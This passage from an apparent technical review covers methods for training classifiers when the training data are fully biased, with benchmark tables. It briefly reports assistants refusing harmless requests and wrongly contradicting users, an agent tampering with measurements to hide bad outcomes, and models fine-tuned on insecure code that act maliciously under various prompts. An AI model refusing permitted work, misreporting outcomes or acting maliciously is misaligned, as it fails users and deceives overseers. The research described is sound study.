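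| CelebA: open mouth and lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: wavy hair and high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| MultiNLI-CC: contradiction and negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis had unlabelled target data, and the researchers used 16 target labels to choose between its heads. The other methods had neither, so much of the difference comes from the extra data. The 7.0% for Waterbirds-CC is also unusually low, since Kirichenko and colleagues reached 38.4% with ordinary training on a similar set. Even so, 82.4% is far higher than either figure. DivDis can also make a model worse, as in the third row.

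Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six fully biased sets. The three simple sets were points on a grid, MNIST/CIFAR pairs, and digits paired with clothing. The others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC, and the two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. For each set, they varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and trained two heads or networks with three random seeds. They then used test labels to match the heads to the two features and measured how much accuracy on both features improved over ordinary training.

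The results mostly followed the assumptions behind the losses. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. DivDis was most accurate at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1. D-BAT's median was low at every mix rate, probably because some of the sets had two features of similar difficulty, so its first network didn't settle on one of them.

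This favours ACE, with two reservations. First, the researchers were testing their own method, and they used the equal split for the balanced sets and the other variant for the unbalanced ones. That choice had a large effect on accuracy, and someone with unlabelled data might not know which variant to use. Second, a method scores higher on the main measure if it recovers the bias attribute, which the makers don't need. However, ACE with a bound of 0.5 was also about as good as or better than the other methods on worst-group accuracy for the intended feature on the three realistic sets.

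ACE's advantage was less clear on standard Waterbirds, where the training set contains counterexamples. ACE with a bound of 0.5 had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% and DivDis had 67.7%, but the gap was well within the variation between runs. Ordinary training scored 51.1% and D-BAT 33.1%.

### Setting the bound without labels

ACE needs a lower bound that is close to the true mix rate but not above it. If the bound is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.1, the method treats 400 ordinary photographs in every 1,000 as disputed. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and comparing the loss on held-out photographs. The loss stays roughly level while the bound is low enough for the heads to separate the disputed photographs, and it should rise once the bound exceeds the true rate. The makers can then choose the highest bound before the rise.

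The rise was very clear on the two synthetic image sets and moderately clear on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The researchers used the true mix rates and test results to decide how large a rise should count. They call this threshold ad hoc, and it may not carry over to other data.

The two groups disagree about how to tune the other settings. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on labelled data like the training set was a good guide for DivDis, but they tested this on standard Waterbirds and CelebA, which contain counterexamples to the bias. In the fully biased sets that Daniels and colleagues tested, the loss on such data was unrelated to DivDis's errors on target data. They instead add the disagreement loss on held-out target photographs to the loss on labelled data. This total predicted ACE's accuracy almost perfectly, but how well it worked for DivDis and D-BAT depended on the mix rate.

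### Measurements that someone has tampered with

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE and DivDis on language models, in a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements. The model has to judge whether an agent's actions had a good outcome, and several measurements provide evidence about the outcome. The measurements are always correct in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The rules "the outcome is good" and "all measurements are positive" therefore agree on every trusted example, as shape and background do for the cats and dogs.

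The researchers used the trusted examples as the labelled set and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data, with an ACE bound of 0.1. The heads could disagree in only one direction, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is really good. If one head predicts "good" and the other "bad", the one predicting "bad" must be tracking the real outcome, so that is the head to keep.

They tested this on two of the benchmark's datasets, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. ACE and DivDis both detected fake positives better than two simple baselines, and ACE did better than DivDis, especially on the dataset of generated stories. Neither beat the best existing detector, which had areas under the ROC curve of 0.985 and 0.961, but ACE came within 0.01 of it on the dataset about a diamond in a vault.

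The best detector looks for untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another. ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might still work if an agent altered all of them consistently, though these experiments didn't test that case.

### Generated images in place of target data

Developers may have no target data with counterexamples. In *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to generate images for the models to disagree on. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. Theirs learns only from the fully biased training set.

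One of their two training sets had 34,998 simple drawings in which colour, orientation, size and shape all determined the label. The other had 1,634 portraits in which ethnicity, gender and age did. The diffusion models still produced combinations that were missing from training, such as hearts and squares in new colours. To count these combinations among the drawings, the researchers used a nearly perfect classifier, and they found three phases of training:

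1. At first, many images have new combinations, but their quality is poor.
2. In the middle phase, the images look realistic and a smaller share of them have new combinations.
3. Towards the end, the images closely match the training set and new combinations become much rarer.

The middle phase provides the most useful images. Scimeca and colleagues generated about 100,000 images at each of many stopping points and trained sets of 100 networks to disagree on them. They used five losses, one adapted from DivDis. They report that the networks became about as diverse as with real images of the missing combinations, and that the method removed the dependence on the main shortcut.

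Finding the right stopping point is harder in a fully biased case, because the classifier that counted new combinations was trained on the complete set of drawings, which included every combination. Without such a classifier, a person could look through the generated images for cats in gardens. The same thing may also not happen with larger photographs, where a diffusion model might never separate an animal from its usual surroundings.

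### Disagreeing about the wrong thing

Two models can disagree without either using the intended feature. Suppose the training photographs come from phones, the target photographs come from a security camera that prints the time in one corner, and the first model classifies animals by the background. The second model could give the same answer as the first when there is no time stamp and the opposite answer when there is one. It would then classify every training photograph correctly and disagree with the first model on every target photograph, without learning anything about animals. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges this weakness, which arises when it is easier to tell the training and target data apart than to learn a different feature. Daniels and colleagues list it as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations.

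Benoit and colleagues proved that disagreement alone gives no guarantee. Four target photographs are enough to show the idea. Write R for a right answer and W for a wrong one, and consider seven models with these results:

RWRW, RRWW, RWWR, WRWR, WWRR, WRRW, WWWW

Any two of these models agree on at most two photographs, so they are as diverse as DivDis requires, yet none classifies more than two photographs correctly. If the number of photographs, N, is any larger power of two, the same construction gives 2N − 1 models that are no better than guessing. A flexible network could learn any of these rules and still classify the whole training set correctly.

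The methods nevertheless work in many tests because networks tend to learn regular features, such as shapes and backgrounds, rather than arbitrary lists of answers. The results therefore depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues used Waterbirds-CC and a set of household objects to test networks that differed in design and pretraining. The second-best network was 10 to 20 points behind the best. No network was best on both sets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which would do well.

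The best network can also change with the unlabelled data. In another test, the researchers divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and kept only training images on which two unintended rules also gave the right label. One rule came easily to a simple fully connected network and the other to a convolutional network. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images, each of which always contradicted one of the rules:

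| Rule that the unlabelled images contradict | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The convolutional network's rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training images were the same throughout. D-BAT worked only when the unlabelled images contradicted the rule that the first model had learned.

Another problem is that the first model may blend the cues. If it uses shape and background equally, a second model that disagrees with it may not classify by shape. On standard Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues reduced blending by giving D-BAT's first network background labels and its second network bird labels. Average accuracy on the birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. They argue that ACE avoids many blends without such labels, because confident answers on the disputed photographs keep the boundary between classes away from dense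 groups of examples. A boundary that blends the two cues would run through those groups.

The number of models also matters. On the four-feature collages, Lee and colleagues used four DivDis heads instead of two, which raised accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% on house numbers but only from 51.5% to 53.4% on vehicles. On Waterbirds-CC, which has two main features, Benoit and colleagues found no benefit from training up to five models. Developers usually don't know how many cues predict the label. With two models and three cues, one model might use the background and the other the camera, leaving the intended feature unused. Teney and colleagues also warn that too many models can divide the intended feature between them, so that one might recognise a cat only by its ears and another only by its tail.

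## Telling the model which feature is intended

Training several disagreeing models postpones the choice of a rule until someone compares the candidates on target examples. A person who knows what the label means can also supply that knowledge at the start of training, so that the animal laboratory and the scene laboratory no longer provide the same input. The knowledge can take the form of a phrase, rewritten examples, or a restriction on which concepts the network may use. Language models contain some of this knowledge before the labelled training begins.

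### Guiding attention with a phrase

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, ask the makers only for a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". Their method, GALS, uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. For every training picture, the program works out which regions raise CLIP's score for the phrase. This gives an attention map A, with values near 1 on the bird and near 0 elsewhere. The program then trains an ordinary image classifier and penalises it for being sensitive to the other regions:

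loss = cross-entropy + λ × (sum over pixels of |∂y/∂x × (1 − A)|)

The derivative ∂y/∂x measures how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes. Suppose A is 0.9 on a cat and 0.1 on the room behind it. One unit of sensitivity to the room then adds 0.9 to the penalty, while one unit of sensitivity to the cat adds 0.1. If the phrase describes the room instead, these two amounts are swapped.

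Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on a fully biased version of Waterbirds with 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| CLIP without further training | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| Simple classifier trained on CLIP's features | 68.4% | 32.2% |
| GALS | 79.7% | 56.7% |

CLIP can usually find the bird but is poor at distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds. GALS uses CLIP only to locate the bird and lets the classifier learn the difference from the labels.

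The researchers also ran the experiment with the two laboratories. They kept the same training set, relabelled the validation and test images by background, and used phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". GALS raised worst-group accuracy on this background task from 72.9% to 80.2%, so the method helped with either task when the phrase matched it.

The phrase was not the only source of information about which feature was intended. Ordinary training, which uses no phrase, averaged 69.8% on the bird task and 86.8% on the background task. A single network could not achieve both averages. The two tasks have the same answers on the bias-aligned half of the test and opposite answers on the other half, so one network's averages can total at most 150%, and these total 156.6%. The networks for the two tasks must therefore have differed, although their training sets were identical. The likely reason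 is the validation images, half of which were counterexamples labelled for the task in question. Petryk and colleagues also used images like these to choose the settings for GALS.

GALS also requires the two cues to occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges people's ages when age is confounded with race. Both appear in the face, so no map can separate them. If CLIP fails to find the object, as it sometimes did with meat on a crowded plate, the classifier doesn't learn to ignore the surroundings.

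### Naming the broader category

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, start from a similar phrase. They call it a superclass, a category that contains all the labels, as "bird" contains waterbirds and landbirds. Their method, SupER, gives the background a place of its own in the network:

1. An encoder compresses each picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the picture from them. The list has two parts.
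2. One classifier predicts the label from the first part, and another predicts it from the second.
3. A penalty makes the first classifier's attention map match CLIP's map for "bird", and the second classifier's map match everything else.
4. After training, the makers use only the first classifier.

The word "bird" is the same for every picture, so it doesn't indicate a picture's label. This reduces the risk that CLIP's own associations between birds and backgrounds affect the classifier.

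Liu and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies on fully biased Waterbirds:

| Method | Worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% |
| GALS | 55.0% |
| Group DRO | 56.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 61.3% |
| SupER | 79.7% |
| Ordinary training and testing with backgrounds removed | 83.0% |

SupER comes close to the last row, which shows what a network can achieve when there is no background to learn. But Group DRO and Just Train Twice also beat ordinary training by 10 to 15 points, even though the training set contains no counterexamples for them to use. Differences of that size may come from tuning. SupER's lead of 17.6 points over the best competing method is harder to attribute to tuning. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, since ordinary training has scored from 7.0% to 46.4% on fully biased versions of Waterbirds.

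The choice of word affects accuracy. On Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with unusual backgrounds at test time, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. Using five phrases instead of one lowered it by 2.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also analysed a linear model with two features whose correlation in training is ρ. If the makers know which feature generates the label, they can use that feature alone, and the expected extra error on target data is proportional to

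σ²/n

where σ² is the noise in the label and n is the number of training examples. This doesn't depend on ρ, so even a very strong correlation does no harm. If both features belong to the superclass and either might generate the label, the best strategy with enough data is to use both. The worst-case error is then proportional to

σ² / (n × (1 − ρ²))

At ρ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 50, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The analysis excludes ρ = 1, but it suggests fairly clearly that in a fully biased set, the word "bird" can rule out the background but not a ring that every waterbird in the set wears on one leg, because the map for "bird" covers the ring too.

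### Removing concepts inside the network

A person can also decide, concept by concept, what a classifier may use. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They trained a linear classifier to predict the profession from the internal state of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

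The individual units of a language model rarely have a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which express the model's internal state x as a combination of directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction v is a feature, and f is its strength in a particular text. Most strengths are zero. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part the dictionary does not capture. The features are easier to interpret than single units. For example, one feature promotes words associated with women in biographies of women.

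Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. The program estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if a feature's strength were zero, and keeps the features with a large effect. It found 67 for the biographies.
2. A person reads the passages in which each feature is strongest and decides whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant.
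3. The program sets those features to zero.
4. Optionally, the makers train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

The person doesn't need to suspect gender beforehand, but must know that the task is about professions. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test. The middle column shows how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, and 50% is ideal:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
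|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 single units chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is one of the strongest results on fully biased data. Selecting features by human judgement did as well on average as selecting them with labelled counterexamples, and better on the worst group. Step 4 is also notable because it uses the same biographies that caused the problem. With most of the gender features removed, the classifier could lower its loss mainly by using the profession, and it did not go back to relying on gender.

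The test was easy in some respects, because it had only two professions and gender is a concept that people recognise quickly. The method also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. The remainder ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal state, and nobody can inspect it for traces of gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used specialised autoencoders that capture rarer concepts, which raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three language models with a faster way of finding the relevant features, and its results were comparable to SHIFT's or slightly better.

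### Why removal can work where erasure fails

SHIFT removes gender from a classifier trained on fully biased data. This seems similar to what the erasure methods tried to do, but SHIFT gets its definition of the unwanted concept from a different source.

In the earlier example, an indoor cat has a background cue of 3 and a shape cue of 1, and an outdoor dog has −3 and −1. Removing the direction that separates these two groups leaves (0, 0) for both animals. If the makers instead estimate the background direction from other pictures, in which animal and background vary separately, removing it leaves (0, 1) for the cat and (0, −1) for the dog, so a classifier can still tell them apart.

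For the biographies, general text serves the same purpose as the other pictures. Marks and colleagues interpreted the features using passages from The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Such text mentions women who aren't nurses and men who aren't professors, so a language model can learn to represent gender separately from profession. Similarly, CLIP can learn from its captions to represent birds separately from landscapes. If two concepts always occurred together in the outside data as well, the dictionary would probably contain features that mix them, and a person couldn't remove one concept without the other.

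### Writing the missing examples

Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite texts to find out which cues a trained classifier uses. Rewritten texts can also be added to the training set. Román Jaimes (2025) did this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* for SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, with the same task and three labels as MultiNLI.

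SNLI as a whole is not fully biased, but some phrases in it have no exceptions. For example, "nobody is" occurs in the second sentence of 1,784 pairs, and all of them have the label "contradiction". To find such phrases, Román Jaimes scores each two-word phrase w and label l by

score = log(count of w with l) × log(p(l|w) ÷ p(l))

where p(l|w) is the share of pairs containing w that have label l. The score for "nobody is" is about 7.5 × 1.1, or 8.2. Taking the logarithm of the count keeps common but uninformative phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list.

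For pairs that contain a high-scoring phrase, a language model then edits the first sentence as little as possible to make a different label correct, and leaves the second sentence unchanged. If the second sentence is "The boys are outside", the model can edit the first so that the boys' trampoline is indoors. The phrase now occurs equally often with two labels, so it no longer helps to predict either. The instruction to leave the second sentence unchanged supplies the outside knowledge that the label describes the relation between the sentences.

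Román Jaimes measured consistency, the share of original and edited pairs for which a classifier gets both versions right. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on the original test fell from 89.4% to 88.4% when training mixed the new examples with an equal number of ordinary ones, and to 84.1% without the ordinary ones. The test pairs were edited the same way as the training pairs, so the result may not hold for other kinds of counterexamples. The initial consistency of 63.5% also means the classifier was already using the first sentence much of the time. A classifier trained on a fully biased set would probably start much lower.

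A generator with the same bias as the training set can reproduce that bias. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports that a language model shown biased records about reoffending generated more records with the same bias, even when the prompt asked only for realistic samples and didn't tell the model to imitate the examples. Someone who shows a generator indoor cats and asks for more cats should therefore expect them to be indoors.

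Asking for a specific missing combination helps, but a failed edit then gets the wrong label. If a model is asked to turn a contradiction into a pair in which the second sentence follows from the first, and the result is still a contradiction, it enters the training set with the new label anyway. A count of phrases and labels would show perfect balance, even though some of the apparent counterexamples would be mislabeled. A model that checks the edits could miss the same mistakes if it shares the generator's bias. Román Jaimes required two models to approve every edit and also checked examples by hand, but one of the models had written the edits. The study didn't test a generator that shared the bias.

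### Preferences from pretraining

A pretrained language model may prefer the intended feature without being told. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured such preferences with 20 fully biased tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and has "the" before "a", while no sentence in the second class has either property. The test sentences follow new templates, and in them the two features disagree. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature.

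The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. Even models with little pretraining could learn the linguistic feature when a task offered only that feature, but they relied on the surface feature when both features fitted the labels. Only the published model chose the linguistic feature with some regularity.

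Learning to represent a feature therefore took much less text than learning to prefer it. Warstadt and colleagues confirmed the trend by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the linguistic feature. All these models are tiny by current standards, so 30 billion words is not a general threshold for language models.

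Like the feature sieve's preference for harder features, this preference helps only if it matches the task. One of the surface features was whether a sentence's words were capitalized, as in a headline, and a model for detecting headlines needs to use that feature.

### Naming the unwanted cue

If a model follows instructions, its developers can describe the bias to it in words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to each training example an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

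In one test, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a language model, to predict the sentiment scores of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this. They trained the model with an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance. The best of six versions of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost through the biased training. Precise instructions worked better than vague ones. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so developers need to know what the bias is.

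The method probably works because the instruction already accounts for the pattern in the labels. If the model gives ambiance reviews high scores when told to, training puts less pressure on it to do so without the instruction. Consistent with this, instructions that changed the model's answers more before training also worked better during training, with a correlation of 0.90.

Product-of-experts training relies on a similar idea, but on a fully biased set it leaves the main network with nothing to learn. This case was easier because Llama 3 could already recognise a positive review, so training only had to avoid spoiling that ability. It also helped that ambiance separated high scores from low ones but not a 3 from a 4, so the model still had to read the reviews to predict the exact score.

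Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. In another test, the training examples taught a model to agree with users about mathematics. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but "respond as if" had much less effect. The unwanted behaviour can also remain hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Although the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. Testing with a single neutral prompt is therefore not enough to show that a model has dropped a shortcut.

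### Making the model agree with itself

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses its fully biased restaurant reviews to test consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related inputs or across repeated attempts. The researchers first trained language models on 2,019 of the reviews, which taught them to treat any mention of ambiance as a sign of a positive review. They then applied consistency training and counted how often the models still followed this shortcut on the counterexamples.

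Five of the methods had the model produce new labels for itself, for example by choosing its most confident answer or by revising a first draft. These methods had no systematic effect. The shortcut became weaker in half of the 173 runs, and the average change for each method was less than four percentage points.

We would expect this if the reviews used for consistency training carry the same bias. A model that labels those reviews by ambiance gives the same labels as one that uses their overall meaning, and it can be just as consistent. Consistency therefore doesn't indicate which rule the developers want.

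Two other methods train on pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training makes its internal states similar. These pairs can add outside knowledge, since someone has to decide which cues are misleading. The first method reduced reliance on the shortcut by an average of 13.2 points, and the second increased it by 9.5 points. With 20 runs each, neither result was statistically significant.

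### Unintended cues in post-training data

The ambiance shortcut is artificial, but similar cues arise by accident when developers turn a language model into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, combines many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that the examples in such a dataset often share incidental properties. For example, if the requests in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal requests with code. The COVID-19 radiographs had the same problem, since the source of an image correlated with its label.

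Some of the resulting errors are odd. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. When given a message about what to do in different kinds of weather, GPT-5.1 replied with a computer program, apparently because the message contained the word "if" several times.

Murray and colleagues built a search program, SURF, to find such errors. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. The program then combines up to five properties of a prompt, such as its topic or format, and asks a language model to write prompts that have them. A second language model scores the answers, and properties that led to bad answers become more likely in the next round. The table shows how many of the 75 prompts that each search returned produced the unwanted behaviour:

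| Model | Unnecessary code | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These percentages describe prompts that the program selected because they caused errors, so errors in everyday use are much rarer. But when the researchers rephrased the prompts and repeated them, the failure rate fell only slightly, so the errors weren't just due to the original wording.

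Tülu 3's training data are public, so Murray and colleagues could trace many of the errors to patterns in the data. They attribute these errors to datasets that were unbalanced or didn't show where a behaviour should stop. These patterns are weaker than a complete bias, since another dataset in the mixture may contain counterexamples. But the developers hadn't known about these cues, and a method such as inoculation prompting can't be used against a cue that nobody has identified. SURF needs a description of the bad behaviour but not of the property that triggers it, so it can help developers find the cue they need to name.

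## Collecting a few counterexamples to choose and test a model

Developers who know the unwanted cue know which photographs to collect, in this case cats outdoors and dogs indoors. A few of these are often enough to choose between two existing models. Retraining a model or measuring its accuracy takes more.

### Why ordinary validation data can't decide

Developers usually choose settings, such as the strength of a regulariser, using validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. If these examples come from the same fully biased collection, the background network scores 100% on them, while the shape network may score slightly lower because some animals are curled up or half hidden. Developers would then choose settings that favour the shortcut.

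Comparing losses leads to the same problem. With spectral decoupling, the penalty strength λ determines the margin at which training settles, whichever cue produces that margin. If the validation photographs have the same margin, their cross-entropy loss is:

| λ | Margin | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.513 |

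The weakest penalty always gives the lowest loss, so makers relying on this comparison would switch it off even if a stronger penalty made the network use shape.

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, report that a poor choice of settings can lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%, even when every option comes from a carefully chosen range. Their training sets contained counterexamples, and they chose settings using validation data labelled by group. They also criticise the Biased Action Recognition dataset for leaving some groups out of its validation data, because most debiasing methods depend heavily on tuning.

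### What published results used instead

Several results for spectral decoupling come from settings that researchers tuned on the test data. Someone without labelled target data can't repeat that tuning and should expect a smaller gain. Teney and colleagues suspect the practice is common, because methods that don't improve test results rarely get published, and researchers probably look at those results while developing a method. They cite an earlier comparison in which methods for handling new image styles lost their advantage when data from the new style wasn't used for tuning and early stopping.

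Teney and colleagues report the score of the best of many models on each test set, arguing that an ideal selection procedure could find that model. That score is an upper limit for anyone who must choose without test labels. On the action photographs, the best of 64 ordinary models that differed only in their random seeds beat the average one by 2.9 points. Adding the diversity penalty raised the best score by another 2.2 points, so choosing with test labels made at least as much difference as the method did.

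They also tested whether a model chosen this way works on other data. They trained 64 models on photographs, cartoons and sketches, chose the one that did best on art paintings, and used it to detect horses and people in a separate image collection. The area under the ROC curve was 0.797 with the diversity penalty and 0.746 with ordinary training. The chosen model's performance on the paintings was therefore not just luck, but choosing it required labelled paintings.

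Daniels and colleagues tune ACE with a loss that needs no target labels, but that loss can't show which of the two heads classifies the animal. With the default equal split, ACE treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so swapping the heads leaves the loss unchanged.

A person can sometimes identify the right head without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps for MNIST/CIFAR pairs, showing which image regions influenced each head. One head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a single training image was enough to choose between them. This works only when the two cues are in different parts of the image.

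### How few labels can settle a choice

When two models disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, exactly one of them is right. A label for that photograph is therefore a vote for one of the models, while a label for a photograph on which they agree doesn't help to choose between them. Suppose the better model is right on a share q of the disputed photographs, and the makers label n of them, where n is odd. If they keep the model with more votes, their chance of keeping the wrong one is

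P(wrong) = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × (1 − q)^k × q^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of n. With q = 0.9 and three labels, the chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. The table gives other cases:

| Better model is right on | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of disputes | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 70% of disputes | 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
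| 60% of disputes | 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |

A few labels are enough only if one model is much better than the other. The calculation also assumes that a good model is among the candidates. If both candidates use the background in slightly different ways, the vote selects the better of two bad models.

The makers must also be able to find disputed photographs, and they should label a random sample that includes both kinds. If they label only cats in gardens, a model that calls every unusual picture a cat will score best. If 5% of the labels are wrong, makers who use three labels will choose the wrong model 5.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% when all the labels are correct.

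Finding disputes requires no labels, because the makers can run both models on unlabelled photographs and compare the answers. This saves a lot of work. If the models disagree on 10% of the target photographs, someone labelling at random needs about 30 labels, on average, to get three disputes. Lee and colleagues derived a general formula for the number of randomly drawn labels that is enough:

m = 2 × (log(2N) − log δ) ÷ Δ²

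N is the number of candidates, δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong choice, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. For two models with q = 0.9, Δ is 0.8 on the disputed photographs but only 0.08 on all target photographs. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 14 labels if the makers draw from the disputed photographs and about 1,370 if they draw from all target photographs. These numbers are higher than necessary, since the exact calculation shows that three disputed photographs are enough. Raising the number of candidates from two to 64 less than doubles the number of labels the formula gives if Δ stays the same.

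In Lee and colleagues' experiment with MNIST/CIFAR pairs, labelling the one image on which the heads disagreed most was enough to find the better head. When images were chosen at random, 32 labels were enough. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with four target labels did better than two other methods with 128, one that added the labelled examples to ordinary training and one that used them to retrain the last layer. DivDis also had a large set of unlabelled target images, so it needed fewer labels but still needed images of the missing combinations.

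### Retraining the last layer

If none of the candidates is good enough, the makers can use the new photographs to change a model. A cheap way to do this is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. After ordinary training, they freeze every layer except the last and replace that one in three steps:

1. Make a balanced set from held-out labelled data, by keeping every example in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
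2. Fit a new last layer to this set, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which helps because the network has more features than the set has examples.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with ten random draws and average the weights.

On standard Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so the balanced set has 532. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Both training sets contain counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This helps explain the method's success, since a new last layer can give the background less weight and still use the bird features the network has learned.

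After fully biased training, a new last layer may not recover the intended feature, as with the vehicles in the paired images. If the new layer fails on the cats and dogs, the feature may be missing, or 20 photographs per group may be too few to fit the layer. The makers can check which by using the same photographs to fit a last layer to the features of a general pretrained network. If that layer works, the number of photographs isn't the problem.

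Even when the feature is present, retraining the last layer may not give it enough influence. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the network's last layer on images with altered textures. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

The new photographs can also introduce a new bias. If the makers add only photos of cats in gardens, all taken with a new camera, the camera becomes a clue to the label. They can prevent this by photographing all four groups with the new camera.

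### Choosing which photographs to label

Makers with thousands of unlabelled photographs can also find examples for retraining by checking where two versions of a model disagree. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) compared a fully trained network with a version saved earlier in training. They requested labels for held-out examples on which the two disagreed, in some cases as few as 20, and used them to retrain the last layer. The worst group made up a larger share of these examples than of the held-out data as a whole.

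On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary class-balanced training and 87.0% for last-layer retraining on group-balanced data. On MultiNLI, the gain was only 1.5 points. LaBonte and colleagues used less than 3% of the held-out class labels for these adjustments and chose settings using a small set with group labels.

All their benchmarks include counterexamples in the training data, and continued training on these can change a network's answers on such examples. If every training example carries the bias, the early and final networks might both use the background and give the same answer for every cat in a garden. The makers would then do better to compare models trained to disagree.

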